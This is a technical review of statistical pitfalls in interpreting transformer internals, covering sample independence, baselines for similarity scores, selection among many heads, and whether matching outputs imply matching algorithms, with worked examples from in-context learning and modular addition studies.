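Finding rare failures requires enough independent sequences. If a head fails on 5% of sequences, a random sample of 59 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 independent samples are needed for a reasonably tight bound on the worst 1% of cases with 95% confidence.

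Many datasets contain fewer independent samples than they appear to. The two researchers paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts to get a million pairs, but treated these as only 1,000 samples. In one task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same altered prompt.

Shared prefixes cause the same problem in a language model, whose output at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. There are 59,049 Mess3 sequences of ten tokens, but at the third position they produce only 27 different outputs, each repeated 2,187 times. Treating the copies as independent makes the standard error about 47 times too small.

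Neighbouring positions in ordinary text overlap too. If scores within a passage have a correlation of 0.1, the mean of 50,000 scores from 100 passages of 500 tokens each is about as precise as the mean of 980 independent scores.

Resampling whole sequences gives a more realistic margin of error. With 100 passages, the researcher draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, keeps every position of each passage drawn, and recalculates the score. After a thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the scores is the margin of error. If the sequences come from a small number of templates, the researcher should resample whole templates. When the data include every possible sequence, as in Mess3, there is no sampling error to estimate, and training several models with different seeds is more useful.

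### Function vectors that encoded the wrong task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation, called a function vector, of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. Researchers extract the vector by averaging the outputs of these heads over many prompts.

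A study from August 2026 used this method on Llama-3.2-3B. The task was to shift a month by a fixed number k, so with k = 3 the answer to February is May. The researchers extracted a vector for every k from 0 to 11, and repeated this with examples from six different sets of months. Every prompt had the same number of examples, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated months more often.

The vectors passed three common checks. First, the model could do the task when the prompt included examples. Second, extracting each vector twice, from separate halves of the prompts, gave two versions with a cosine similarity of 0.980 for the full set of months and 0.991 to 0.993 for the restricted sets. Third, adding the vectors to prompts without examples raised average accuracy, even for the worst set, where it rose from 0.08 to 0.26.

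The researchers then looked at which months the model gave as answers. Vectors from the smaller sets mostly made it name a month next to the one in the question, whatever k was. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the share of answers that were neighbouring months from the share that were correct. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct month is the same as a neighbouring month or easily confused with one.

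| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, hardest shift | Correct minus neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The high cosine between halves shows only that both halves give nearly the same average. If each half contains 50 prompts with independent noise, we would expect a cosine of 0.98 between the two averages even if vectors from two single prompts had a cosine of only 0.5. A component common to all twelve shifts also made up 80–95% of the vectors, so the comparison provides little evidence about the part that encodes k.

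The accuracy check missed the failure because it averaged over all twelve shifts. Without a vector, the model repeated the month in the question, which is correct only for a shift of k = 0, so its accuracy was 1/12, or 0.08. Getting shifts of 0, 1 and 11 right and the other nine wrong would give 3/12, or 0.25, almost exactly the accuracy the researchers measured. Their measure of correct minus neighbouring answers detected the failure because it used only shifts on which the two hypotheses disagree.

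Several controls suggest that the fault was in the vectors, not the model. With examples in the prompt, the model did just as well on months missing from the examples. The September–December vectors also failed on those four months, where every answer was a neighbouring month, so unfamiliar months don't explain the result. The researchers tried 672 combinations of layer and strength for adding the faulty vectors, and none produced more correct answers than neighbouring months. To set thresholds for their tests, they shuffled the real vectors between values of k. Thresholds from random data were about 150 times too low in two tests and 100 times too high in another.

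The researchers blame the failures on the small number of distinct months per prompt. This fits a finding in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that a prompt's function vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from its examples. Repeating the same three months adds few new contributions. But all four sets that failed were runs of consecutive months, which may have suggested a "neighbouring month" task. Testing prompts with four months spread evenly over the year would separate the two explanations. The result comes from one model and one kind of task. A second extraction method failed even with all twelve months, so it could not confirm the pattern.

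## What should a similarity score be compared with?

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.19 is high depends on what it would be if the hypothesis were false. In one debate about in-context learning, a better estimate of that baseline removed most of the evidence.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that examples in a prompt change a GPT-style model much as finetuning on those examples would. Finetuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. In their proposal, gradient descent would act on the transformer's own weights, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' gradient step trains a small linear model implied by the prompt.

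The proposal starts from algebra. A gradient step on a linear layer adds one term to its weight matrix for each training example, the product of an error signal e_i and an input x_i. For a new input q, these terms contribute Σ e_i (x_i · q), which is linear attention with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues read this in reverse. Without the softmax, attention to the examples in the prompt adds

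Σ W_V x_i · (W_K x_i · q)

to a head's result, where W_K is the key matrix and q the query. This is the same as if the head's weights had changed. But the identity holds for any value and key matrices, even random ones, so it can't show that a trained model imitates finetuning. That has to come from measurements.

### The original measurements

Dai and colleagues tested models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification datasets. They ran each model on test questions in three ways: with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and zero-shot again after finetuning on the same examples. Finetuning changed only the key and value matrices, with one step per example.

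Their main measure is SimAOU, the similarity of attention output updates. Let z be an attention layer's zero-shot output at the last token, and h_ICL and h_FT its outputs with examples in the prompt and after finetuning. Scale all three to length 1. Then

SimAOU = cosine of (h_ICL − z) and (h_FT − z)

averaged over questions and layers. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger. With random updates in place of the finetuning updates, it was 0.002 and −0.001.

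The second measure, SimAM, compares attention maps by taking the cosine between the pre-softmax scores that the last token gives to the question's tokens. The baseline was the model before finetuning, which is much more informative than noise. Finetuning raised the similarity to in-context learning from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger. However, more than half of each increase came from one dataset, AGNews, and the larger model showed no increase on two of the six datasets.

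Cosine similarity between scores taken before the softmax is also partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score can change the cosine without changing the attention patterns. For example, the scores (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but subtracting 2 from every score lowers it to −1. Subtracting each map's average score first would avoid this.

Dai and colleagues also report that in-context learning gave the right answer to most of the questions that finetuning had corrected. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the smaller model with examples in the prompt got 91.8% of these questions right, but it also got 92.7% of all SST2 questions right. It would be fairer to compare the 91.8% with how often in-context learning corrects any question that the zero-shot model got wrong.

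### Agreement created by normalising

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that SimAOU can be high for two unrelated updates, because Dai and colleagues scaled the outputs to length 1 before subtracting.

Suppose z has length 1, and in-context learning and finetuning add random vectors r and r′ to it. Both have a squared length of 3 and are perpendicular to z and to each other. The new outputs z + r and z + r′ then have length √(1 + 3) = 2. Scaling them to length 1 and subtracting z gives

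(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2

Both differences now contain −z. The dot product of r − z and r′ − z is 1, and each has a squared length of 4, so their cosine is 1/4. Without the scaling, the differences would be r and r′, with a cosine of 0.

For updates with k times the squared length of z, the same steps give

cosine = ½ · (1 − 1/√(1 + k))

This is 0.15 for k = 1 and 0.25 for k = 3, and it approaches 0.5 as the updates grow. In the limit, the three scaled outputs are perpendicular to each other, so their tips form an equilateral triangle. The two differences are sides of that triangle, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5.

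Unrelated updates with about 1.5 times the squared length of z would score 0.186, the average that Dai and colleagues report for the smaller model. This doesn't mean the reported score is entirely an artefact. If unrelated updates differ in length, they score the geometric mean of the formula's values for the two lengths, so one very small update is enough to bring the score close to zero.

The learning rate therefore affects the score. Dai and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset by validation accuracy. In the smaller model, it ranged from 0.00016 on SST5 to 0.2 on AGNews. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurements on that model with three random seeds, SimAOU was 0.09 on SST5 and 0.31 on AGNews. Leaving out the scaling reduced these scores to 0.04 and 0.18, and lowered the average over all six datasets from 0.187 to 0.102.

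The random baseline scored about 0, so its updates can't have contained much of the shared −z, and it therefore did not reveal the problem. A better baseline would add a random vector of realistic length to the zero-shot output, then apply the same scaling and subtraction as for the real updates.

### Untrained models score as high

Unlike random updates, the updates from in-context learning and finetuning also come from the same examples and from passing the same question through the same network. Even without the scaling, this could make them similar in any transformer, whatever it has learned.

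To test this, Deutch and colleagues computed the scores for a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. They also computed them for a model that kept the trained embeddings and normalisation layers but had random weights everywhere else. The SimAOU scores below omit the scaling, and the attention-map measure compares *changes* from the zero-shot map, since the zero-shot part can dominate the original SimAM.

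| Measure | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAOU | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SimAOU | Trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| SimAOU | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Change in attention map | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in attention map | Trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
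| Change in attention map | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On SimAOU, the untrained model matches or beats the trained one on every dataset except CB. With trained embeddings only, the average is 0.12, against 0.09 for the fully trained model. Results for the attention maps are more mixed. Training clearly helps on SST5, where the score is 0.31 with training and at most 0.05 without it, and helps less on SST2 and Subj. It does not help on MR, and on CB the untrained model does just as well.

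Deutch and colleagues call this strong evidence against the finetuning hypothesis, but that evidence comes from the low scores, not from the tie with an untrained model. A cosine of 0.10 means that the finetuning update accounts for only 1% of the squared length of the in-context update, whereas the tie means only that SimAOU doesn't support the hypothesis. The test also assumes that every layer imitates its own finetuning update. As Deutch and colleagues acknowledge, a looser correspondence could still exist, and they tested only one model, mostly on sentiment datasets.

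They also tried a different target, a variant of finetuning in which each layer trains on its own prediction of the next token. In ordinary finetuning, the update to an early layer depends on gradients from later layers, but in a forward pass an attention layer receives nothing from later layers. The variant raised average SimAOU from 0.102 to 0.167 and the attention-map score from 0.267 to 0.336.

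The two kinds of finetuning update had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with each other, so two quite different targets can both get low positive scores. Deutch and colleagues compared the variant with untrained models finetuned in the ordinary way. The matching baseline would be an untrained model finetuned layer by layer, particularly because the variant has larger gradients.

### Stronger baselines

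A useful baseline keeps everything about the comparison except what the hypothesis claims. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the main options are:

| Baseline | What it can explain away |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Agreement expected from the number of dimensions alone |
| Random subspaces | Agreement due to the few directions a head can write in |
| Untrained model | Agreement due to the architecture and shared input |
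| Trained embeddings, random layers | Agreement due to what the model stores about single tokens |
| Other heads in the trained model | Agreement that any trained head would show |
| A simple rival target | Agreement that a simpler hypothesis also predicts |

Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated how much two heads' subspaces would overlap if the subspaces were random. In GPT-2 small, each head reads and writes through 64 of 768 dimensions, and the overlap measure runs from 0 to 64. For random subspaces it averages 64²/768 = 5.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. With real weights, even the pairing of weight matrices closest to this distribution had a noticeably different spread, so Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution in using the random distribution for significance tests and recommend a baseline built from the observed weights. For a head's output, the equivalent is to draw random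 vectors with the same covariance as its real outputs.

**Untrained models.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this baseline into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study whose authors put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to social emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the whole analysis again on B randomised networks and calculating

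p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With three untrained networks, p can't be lower than 0.25. With 20, it can reach 0.048.

In one experiment, linear classifiers learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

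An untrained head can also score well against a derived target. Suppose the target for an induction head is its own value vector at the correct position. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its output is close to the average of all visible value vectors. For n perpendicular value vectors of equal length, the cosine between their average and any one of them is 1/√n, or 0.32 for ten positions. In Mess3, a linear map could read the latest token from an untrained model's residual stream, and this token alone accounts for about 70% of the variation in the constrained belief.

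Comparing a score with one from the trained embeddings alone shows how much of it comes from knowledge about single tokens, which an untrained model can't show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests this with Pythia-160m, a small language model, by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A linear map from the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered it to 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. If the trained layers were compared only with guessing, information already in the embeddings would seem to come from the layers.

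It helps to score every head in the trained model against the target and see whether the proposed one stands out. The other heads are subject to any anisotropy that training has created, whereas heads in an untrained model are not. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* does something similar for interventions, by subtracting the accuracy that remains after removing the same number of random heads. Comparing with other heads can be too strict a test if several heads do the same job, because the proposed head then won't stand out even if the hypothesis is right.

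**A simple rival target.** A head can beat all these baselines and still follow a simpler rule than the hypothesis proposes. For example, in transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, researchers have read attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compares this reading with plain correlation between the genes' activity. The best layer beat correlation by only 0.040, a statistically significant difference but a much smaller achievement than beating chance.

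The choice of baseline also depends on what the comparison ignores. Applying the same random rotation to all of a head's outputs takes very little compute and destroys any match with a target that specifies directions. But if the researcher fits a free linear map between output and target, as in Mess3, the map undoes the rotation and the rotated baseline scores as high as the real head.

### Choosing the best of many heads

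Many studies score every head and report the best. Even if no head has anything to do with the hypothesis, one will score well by chance.

In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) applied to GPT-2 a theory that treats tokens as interacting magnetic spins. For 20 prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Germany, they calculated how strongly each of the 144 heads should favour the right token over a wrong one. They then correlated these values with the full model's actual preference. The strongest correlation was about −0.70 (p < 0.001), for head 5 in layer 3.

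That p-value would be right for a head chosen in advance. With 20 prompts, an unrelated head has a correlation beyond 0.6 in either direction about 0.5% of the time. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one of 144 does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.5

About half of all such searches would find a correlation of 0.6 or more by chance alone. The 5% significance threshold is a correlation of 0.72, slightly above the reported value, and the corrected p-value is about 0.1. Heads in the same model are not fully independent, so the true p-value is probably lower than that, but it is still well above the original p-value.

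The calculated value is the head's own push towards the right token, so the most natural prediction is a positive correlation. Bhattacharjee and Lee accepted either sign and took a negative one to mean that the head works against the right answer. This flexibility raised the typical best result by chance from about 0.56 to 0.60.

Bhattacharjee and Lee report no correction for the number of heads and no test on new prompts. As a safeguard, they intervened on one of the same 20 prompts, which was about what cows eat. The model already preferred the wrong answer to this prompt by 0.85. Removing a head that works against the right answer should have reduced this gap, but the gap grew slightly, to 0.88. Removing a control head with a low correlation increased it to 1.72. They conclude that the output depends on many heads whose roles vary with context. They also present the interventions as confirming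 a causal link, which this result doesn't support.

The simplest remedy is to choose the head on one set of prompts and test it on another. For a single preselected head tested on 20 new prompts, a correlation of only 0.44 is significant at the 5% level. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, selects the heads that attend most to the relevant letters on some blocks of conversation and measures them only on others.

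If new data are not available, the baseline has to include the search. For the GPT-2 example, the researcher would:

1. Shuffle the model's 20 preferences among the prompts.
2. Recompute the correlation for all 144 heads with the same shuffle.
3. Record the largest correlation in either direction.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the result reaches 0.69.

Using one shuffle for all heads preserves the correlations between them, so the test doesn't have to assume that they are independent.

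### Selection over layers and training steps

Gröger and colleagues use this method for comparisons between whole models, where researchers often report the most similar pair of layers. More layers give more chances of a lucky match. In simulations with purely random data, the highest similarity rose steadily as the number of layers went from 2 to 128. Repeating the entire search on shuffled data solved the problem, but correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not.

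They turn the result into a calibrated score. If τ is the value that the search exceeds on only 5% of shuffles, the score is

(observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed value is below τ. An observed maximum of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2. The shuffles have to respect any groups in the data, for the same reason that mismatched pairs have to come from the same position.

A score that passes this test shows agreement beyond chance, but the kind of agreement depends on the measure. Calibration weakened the trend in CKA and other global measures, but more capable language and vision models still agreed more on which items are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the models share only local structure.

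*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the local measure used only *which* items are related, while the global ones also used numerical similarities. The paper adds a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It connects all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that two models share. With the same calibration, this measure also increased with model capability. When the lengths of the links had to agree as well, the trend weakened at both scales.

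Searching for the highest-scoring step inflates scores in the same way, whether the steps are training checkpoints or stages of an experiment. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes more and more heads to find the point of greatest damage. It averages the curves of all models before taking the peak. Averaging each model's own peak would give a higher number, because each model would contribute the step where random variation added to the damage.

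## Do matching outputs mean the same algorithm?

Some algorithms agree because their task has only one right answer. If the labels contain no noise and there are more independent examples than input dimensions, exactly one weight vector fits them all. Gradient descent reaches it after enough steps, Newton's method needs far fewer, and ordinary least squares calculates it directly. Once they have converged, their outputs have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and with those of any other correct solver.

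The methods differ in how they get there. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means that it uses only the slope of the loss. Newton's method is second-order, so it also uses the curvature. For linear regression, the curvature is given by the matrix S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, and the version called iterative Newton improves an estimate M of its inverse:

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k, with the weight estimate w_k = M_k · Σ y_i x_i

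Take again the point (1, 0) with label 2 and the point (0, 1) with label −1, with a learning rate of 1. If M starts at half the identity matrix, the two methods pass through the same estimates at different speeds:

| Gradient steps | Newton iterations | Estimate of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, −0.5) |
| 2 | 1 | (1.5, −0.75) |
| 4 | 2 | (1.875, −0.938) |
| 8 | 3 | (1.992, −0.996) |

The same thing happens with any inputs if M starts at η/N times the identity matrix. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix, while each Newton iteration doubles the number of multiplications. So k Newton iterations give exactly the same result as 2ᵏ gradient steps, and comparing results at a single stage cannot distinguish the two algorithms.

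### Pairing layers with steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, therefore compared whole sequences of estimates. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 8 softmax heads per layer on noiseless regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. Then they froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer, so that every layer produced a prediction. (A readout shows what a linear map can extract at that layer, which is not necessarily what later layers use.)

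They used two measures of agreement:

- **Similarity of errors.** List an algorithm's prediction errors after 1, 2, 3 and up to 40 examples, take the cosine between two algorithms' lists, and average over sequences.
- **Similarity of induced weights.** Keep the examples fixed, record the predictions for many test inputs, and fit a weight vector to those predictions. Take the cosine between two algorithms' fitted vectors, and average over prompt lengths and sequences.

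The cosine similarity between errors can be high even when a layer has computed nothing useful. After layer 2, the errors have a cosine of 0.953 with those of a single gradient step, but the cosine for the induced weights is −0.002. Both sets of predictions are probably close to zero, so each error is roughly the negative of its label, and the two sets of errors match because the labels are the same.

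Fu and colleagues compare a layer with an iterative algorithm by pairing it with the number of steps that gives the highest similarity. Choosing the maximum raises the score, but it also shows how fast the transformer progresses, measured in steps of the other algorithm. The table gives the best-matching number of steps for four layers, with the similarity of errors in brackets. Fu and colleagues tried gradient descent at 1 step and then at multiples of 50. Conjugate gradient is a faster relative of gradient descent that chooses its directions so that later steps don't undo earlier ones.

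| Layer | Newton iterations | Gradient steps | Conjugate gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 200 (0.974) | 12 to 18 (0.982) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 or more (0.986) | 37 or more (0.994) |

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer adds about three Newton iterations. The number of conjugate gradient steps roughly doubles with each layer at first, and the number of ordinary gradient steps rises into the hundreds.

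### Why the trend is more informative than the score

On the scores alone, conjugate gradient would be the closest match to the transformer at all four layers, by a narrow margin. At the last layer, its errors and Newton's both have a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the transformer's, and gradient descent's have 0.987. With induced weights instead of errors, gradient descent scores higher than Newton at the last layer, 0.978 to 0.974.

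These high scores are weak evidence of the same algorithm, because any accurate model would get them. With 20 or more examples, only one weight vector fits. With fewer, many fit, but all these methods converge to the shortest one from a suitable starting point. The shortest vector is also the best possible estimate when the hidden vector comes from a standard normal distribution, as it did here.

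The best-matching step number has to increase with depth for almost any two algorithms that converge to the same answer, so only the shape of the increase is informative. Every layer has the same architecture and performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, so if the layers were repeating one algorithm, we would expect each to add about the same number of steps. Newton's method fits this pattern. Under gradient descent, a single late layer would have to perform hundreds of steps, each depending on the result of the last.

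The matching number of Newton iterations is less certain near the end of the network. At layer 9, anything from 17 to 22 iterations gives a cosine of at least 0.990. The cosine varies more with the number of iterations in earlier layers. At layer 4, it is 0.816 for one iteration, 0.923 for five and 0.874 for eight. Most of the evidence for a steady pace therefore comes from the middle layers.

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on ill-conditioned data, whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Half the directions had a variance of 100 and half had a variance of 1. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge because its learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress in the shallow ones slow. The transformer matched Newton's method at 21 iterations, the same number as before.

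The directions were random and different for every prompt, so a fixed matrix in the weights, like the preconditioner Ahn and colleagues derived for a single linear head, couldn't correct for them. The transformer had to estimate the curvature from the examples. Yet the final scores again barely differ, at 0.988 for Newton's method and 0.986 for gradient descent.

A cosine score is hard to interpret by itself. Fu and colleagues compared the errors of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, with those of online gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time. The cosine was 0.954, and they conclude that the two are similar. But the transformer's errors had a cosine of 0.957 with those of ordinary gradient descent, and they reject the hypothesis that the transformer uses that algorithm.

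Fu and colleagues have better evidence about the LSTM from a separate test, in which they tested the models again on examples from earlier in the prompt. The LSTM and online gradient descent did better on recent examples than on old ones. Newton's method after five iterations did equally well on both, although its average error was about the same as the LSTM's.

### A class of algorithms

BFGS, which estimates the curvature from how the gradient changes between steps, also advances at a constant rate relative to layers 6 to 11, so the steady pace does not distinguish it from Newton's method. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximately implements "some second-order method".

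They also prove that a transformer can run iterative Newton, using one layer per iteration plus eight layers for setup and readout. This construction would need 28 layers for 20 iterations, but the trained model gets equally far in nine layers. The trained model therefore can't be running the construction as written, even though its outputs match those of iterative Newton.

The distinction between gradient descent and second-order methods has also become less clear. Fu and colleagues mention in a later note that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and converges at a second-order rate. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion, which is about speed. But it also means that "the transformer runs a form of gradient descent" and "the transformer runs a second-order method" could both be true.

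Von Oswald and colleagues had already found something similar in transformers with several linear attention layers. These models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and their sensitivities agreed less well with the plain target as training went on. A variant called GD++ fitted much better. Along with each gradient step, it transforms the inputs:

x ← (I − γS) x

where γ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. If S has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and γ is 0.1, the new eigenvalues are 4 · 0.6² = 1.44 and 1 · 0.9² = 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. At the best learning rate, a gradient step would have left up to 60% of the error before the transformation, and leaves at most 28% after it.

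For a two-layer model that applies the same layer twice, GD++ needed one learning rate and one γ. It matched the trained model closely, including on inputs outside the training range, and the midpoint between the trained and constructed weights also worked. For a five-layer model with separate weights, each layer needed its own learning rate and γ, for a total of ten tuned parameters. The agreement was again almost perfect, but the midpoint had a higher loss.

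Ten parameters are few compared with the thousands of sequences in the comparison, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the match. The larger concern is that the researchers changed the hypothesis after plain gradient descent failed, and a different change might have fitted just as well. The midpoint failed either because the network runs another algorithm or because it runs GD++ with weights arranged in a way that the simple rescaling could not correct. Von Oswald and colleagues left the search for a better correction to future work.

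In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that similar models don't follow Newton's method exactly either. They trained linear-attention models with one to six layers on 10-dimensional regression and compared them with two versions of the method. The standard, second-order version squares the remaining error at every step, and a third-order version cubes it. The trained models' predictions fell between the two.

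Starting from a matrix A, one linear attention layer can produce terms up to A³, and two layers can reach A⁹. Standard Newton iteration, which is second-order, reaches A³ after one step and A⁷ after two, while the third-order version reaches A⁵ and then A¹⁷. These counts suggest that a trained network can do slightly more per layer than standard Newton does per step, but less than the third-order version.

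The agreement also depended on the range of inputs. Giannou and colleagues kept the examples fixed and varied one coordinate of the test input. Under any version of Newton's method, the prediction changes linearly with this coordinate. The trained model's predictions changed linearly only within the usual range, so Giannou and colleagues concluded that the model had not learned the underlying linear function.

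### Clock and pizza

Two networks can also agree on every answer but use different intermediate calculations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, so that the sum starts again from 0 after 58. They focused on networks whose embeddings placed the numbers around circles, as about a third of their one-layer transformers did. The clock algorithm, one known way to add on a circle, adds the two angles, as you do when you add three hours to ten o'clock. This requires the network to multiply coordinates of the two embeddings.

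The alternative that Zhong and colleagues propose, the pizza algorithm, takes the average of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have averages on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the average is near. It can do this with absolute values. For a candidate answer c, the two algorithms produce these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

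where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. But the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish their sums. Networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings.

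If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, its scores would have a centred cosine of about 0.90 with the clock formula. The pizza formula has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and the cosine equals that factor's mean (0.64) divided by its root-mean-square value (0.71). Zhong and colleagues found a similar overlap in a network with constant attention weights. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, but the clock formula also explained 75%, so a researcher who tested only the clock formula might have accepted it.

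Zhong and colleagues used two tests on which the algorithms should differ. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the same change to either one should have the same effect on the output. The average cosine between the output's gradients with respect to the two embeddings was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for one with ordinary attention. The other test measures how much of the variation in the correct answer's score is unrelated to the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. They concluded that the first network used the pizza algorithm and the second used the clock algorithm.

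More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of neighbouring candidates, and several circles together single out one. The number of circles grows with the logarithm of the modulus in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention.

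Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons in two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both networks, the input pairs filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and two directions contained more than 99% of the variance. If a network added angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point on the edge of a circle. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise naturally.

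This result doesn't account for the gap between gradient similarities of 0.99 and 0.33, so the two networks do differ in some way. Whether they run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. In a check against a derived target, the formula sets that level of detail, so the clock and pizza formulas are different targets even if both are versions of one more general method.

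### How many explanations fit one network?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the same is true of mechanistic explanations. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps:

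- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The two formulas always give the same result, but their intermediate values can differ. For both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two bracketed steps of the first formula give 1 and 0. Those of the second give 1 and 0 for one input, and 0 and 1 for the other.

Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each subnetwork had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate formulas and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps might be. This search used a stricter, causal test, which required that changing the neurons have the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the formula. Even so, 159 placements passed perfectly,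 including some for each formula.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for attention heads. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and each intermediate value is a single bit. A derived target for a head specifies many numbers for each of thousands of sequences, which rules out far more alternatives. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers alone.

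One reply, which they discuss themselves, is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Similarly, knowing that Fu and colleagues' transformer uses some second-order method is enough to predict that it will cope with ill-conditioned data and that gradient descent with the same number of steps won't. That prediction doesn't depend on whether the layers run Newton's method, BFGS or an unnamed method.

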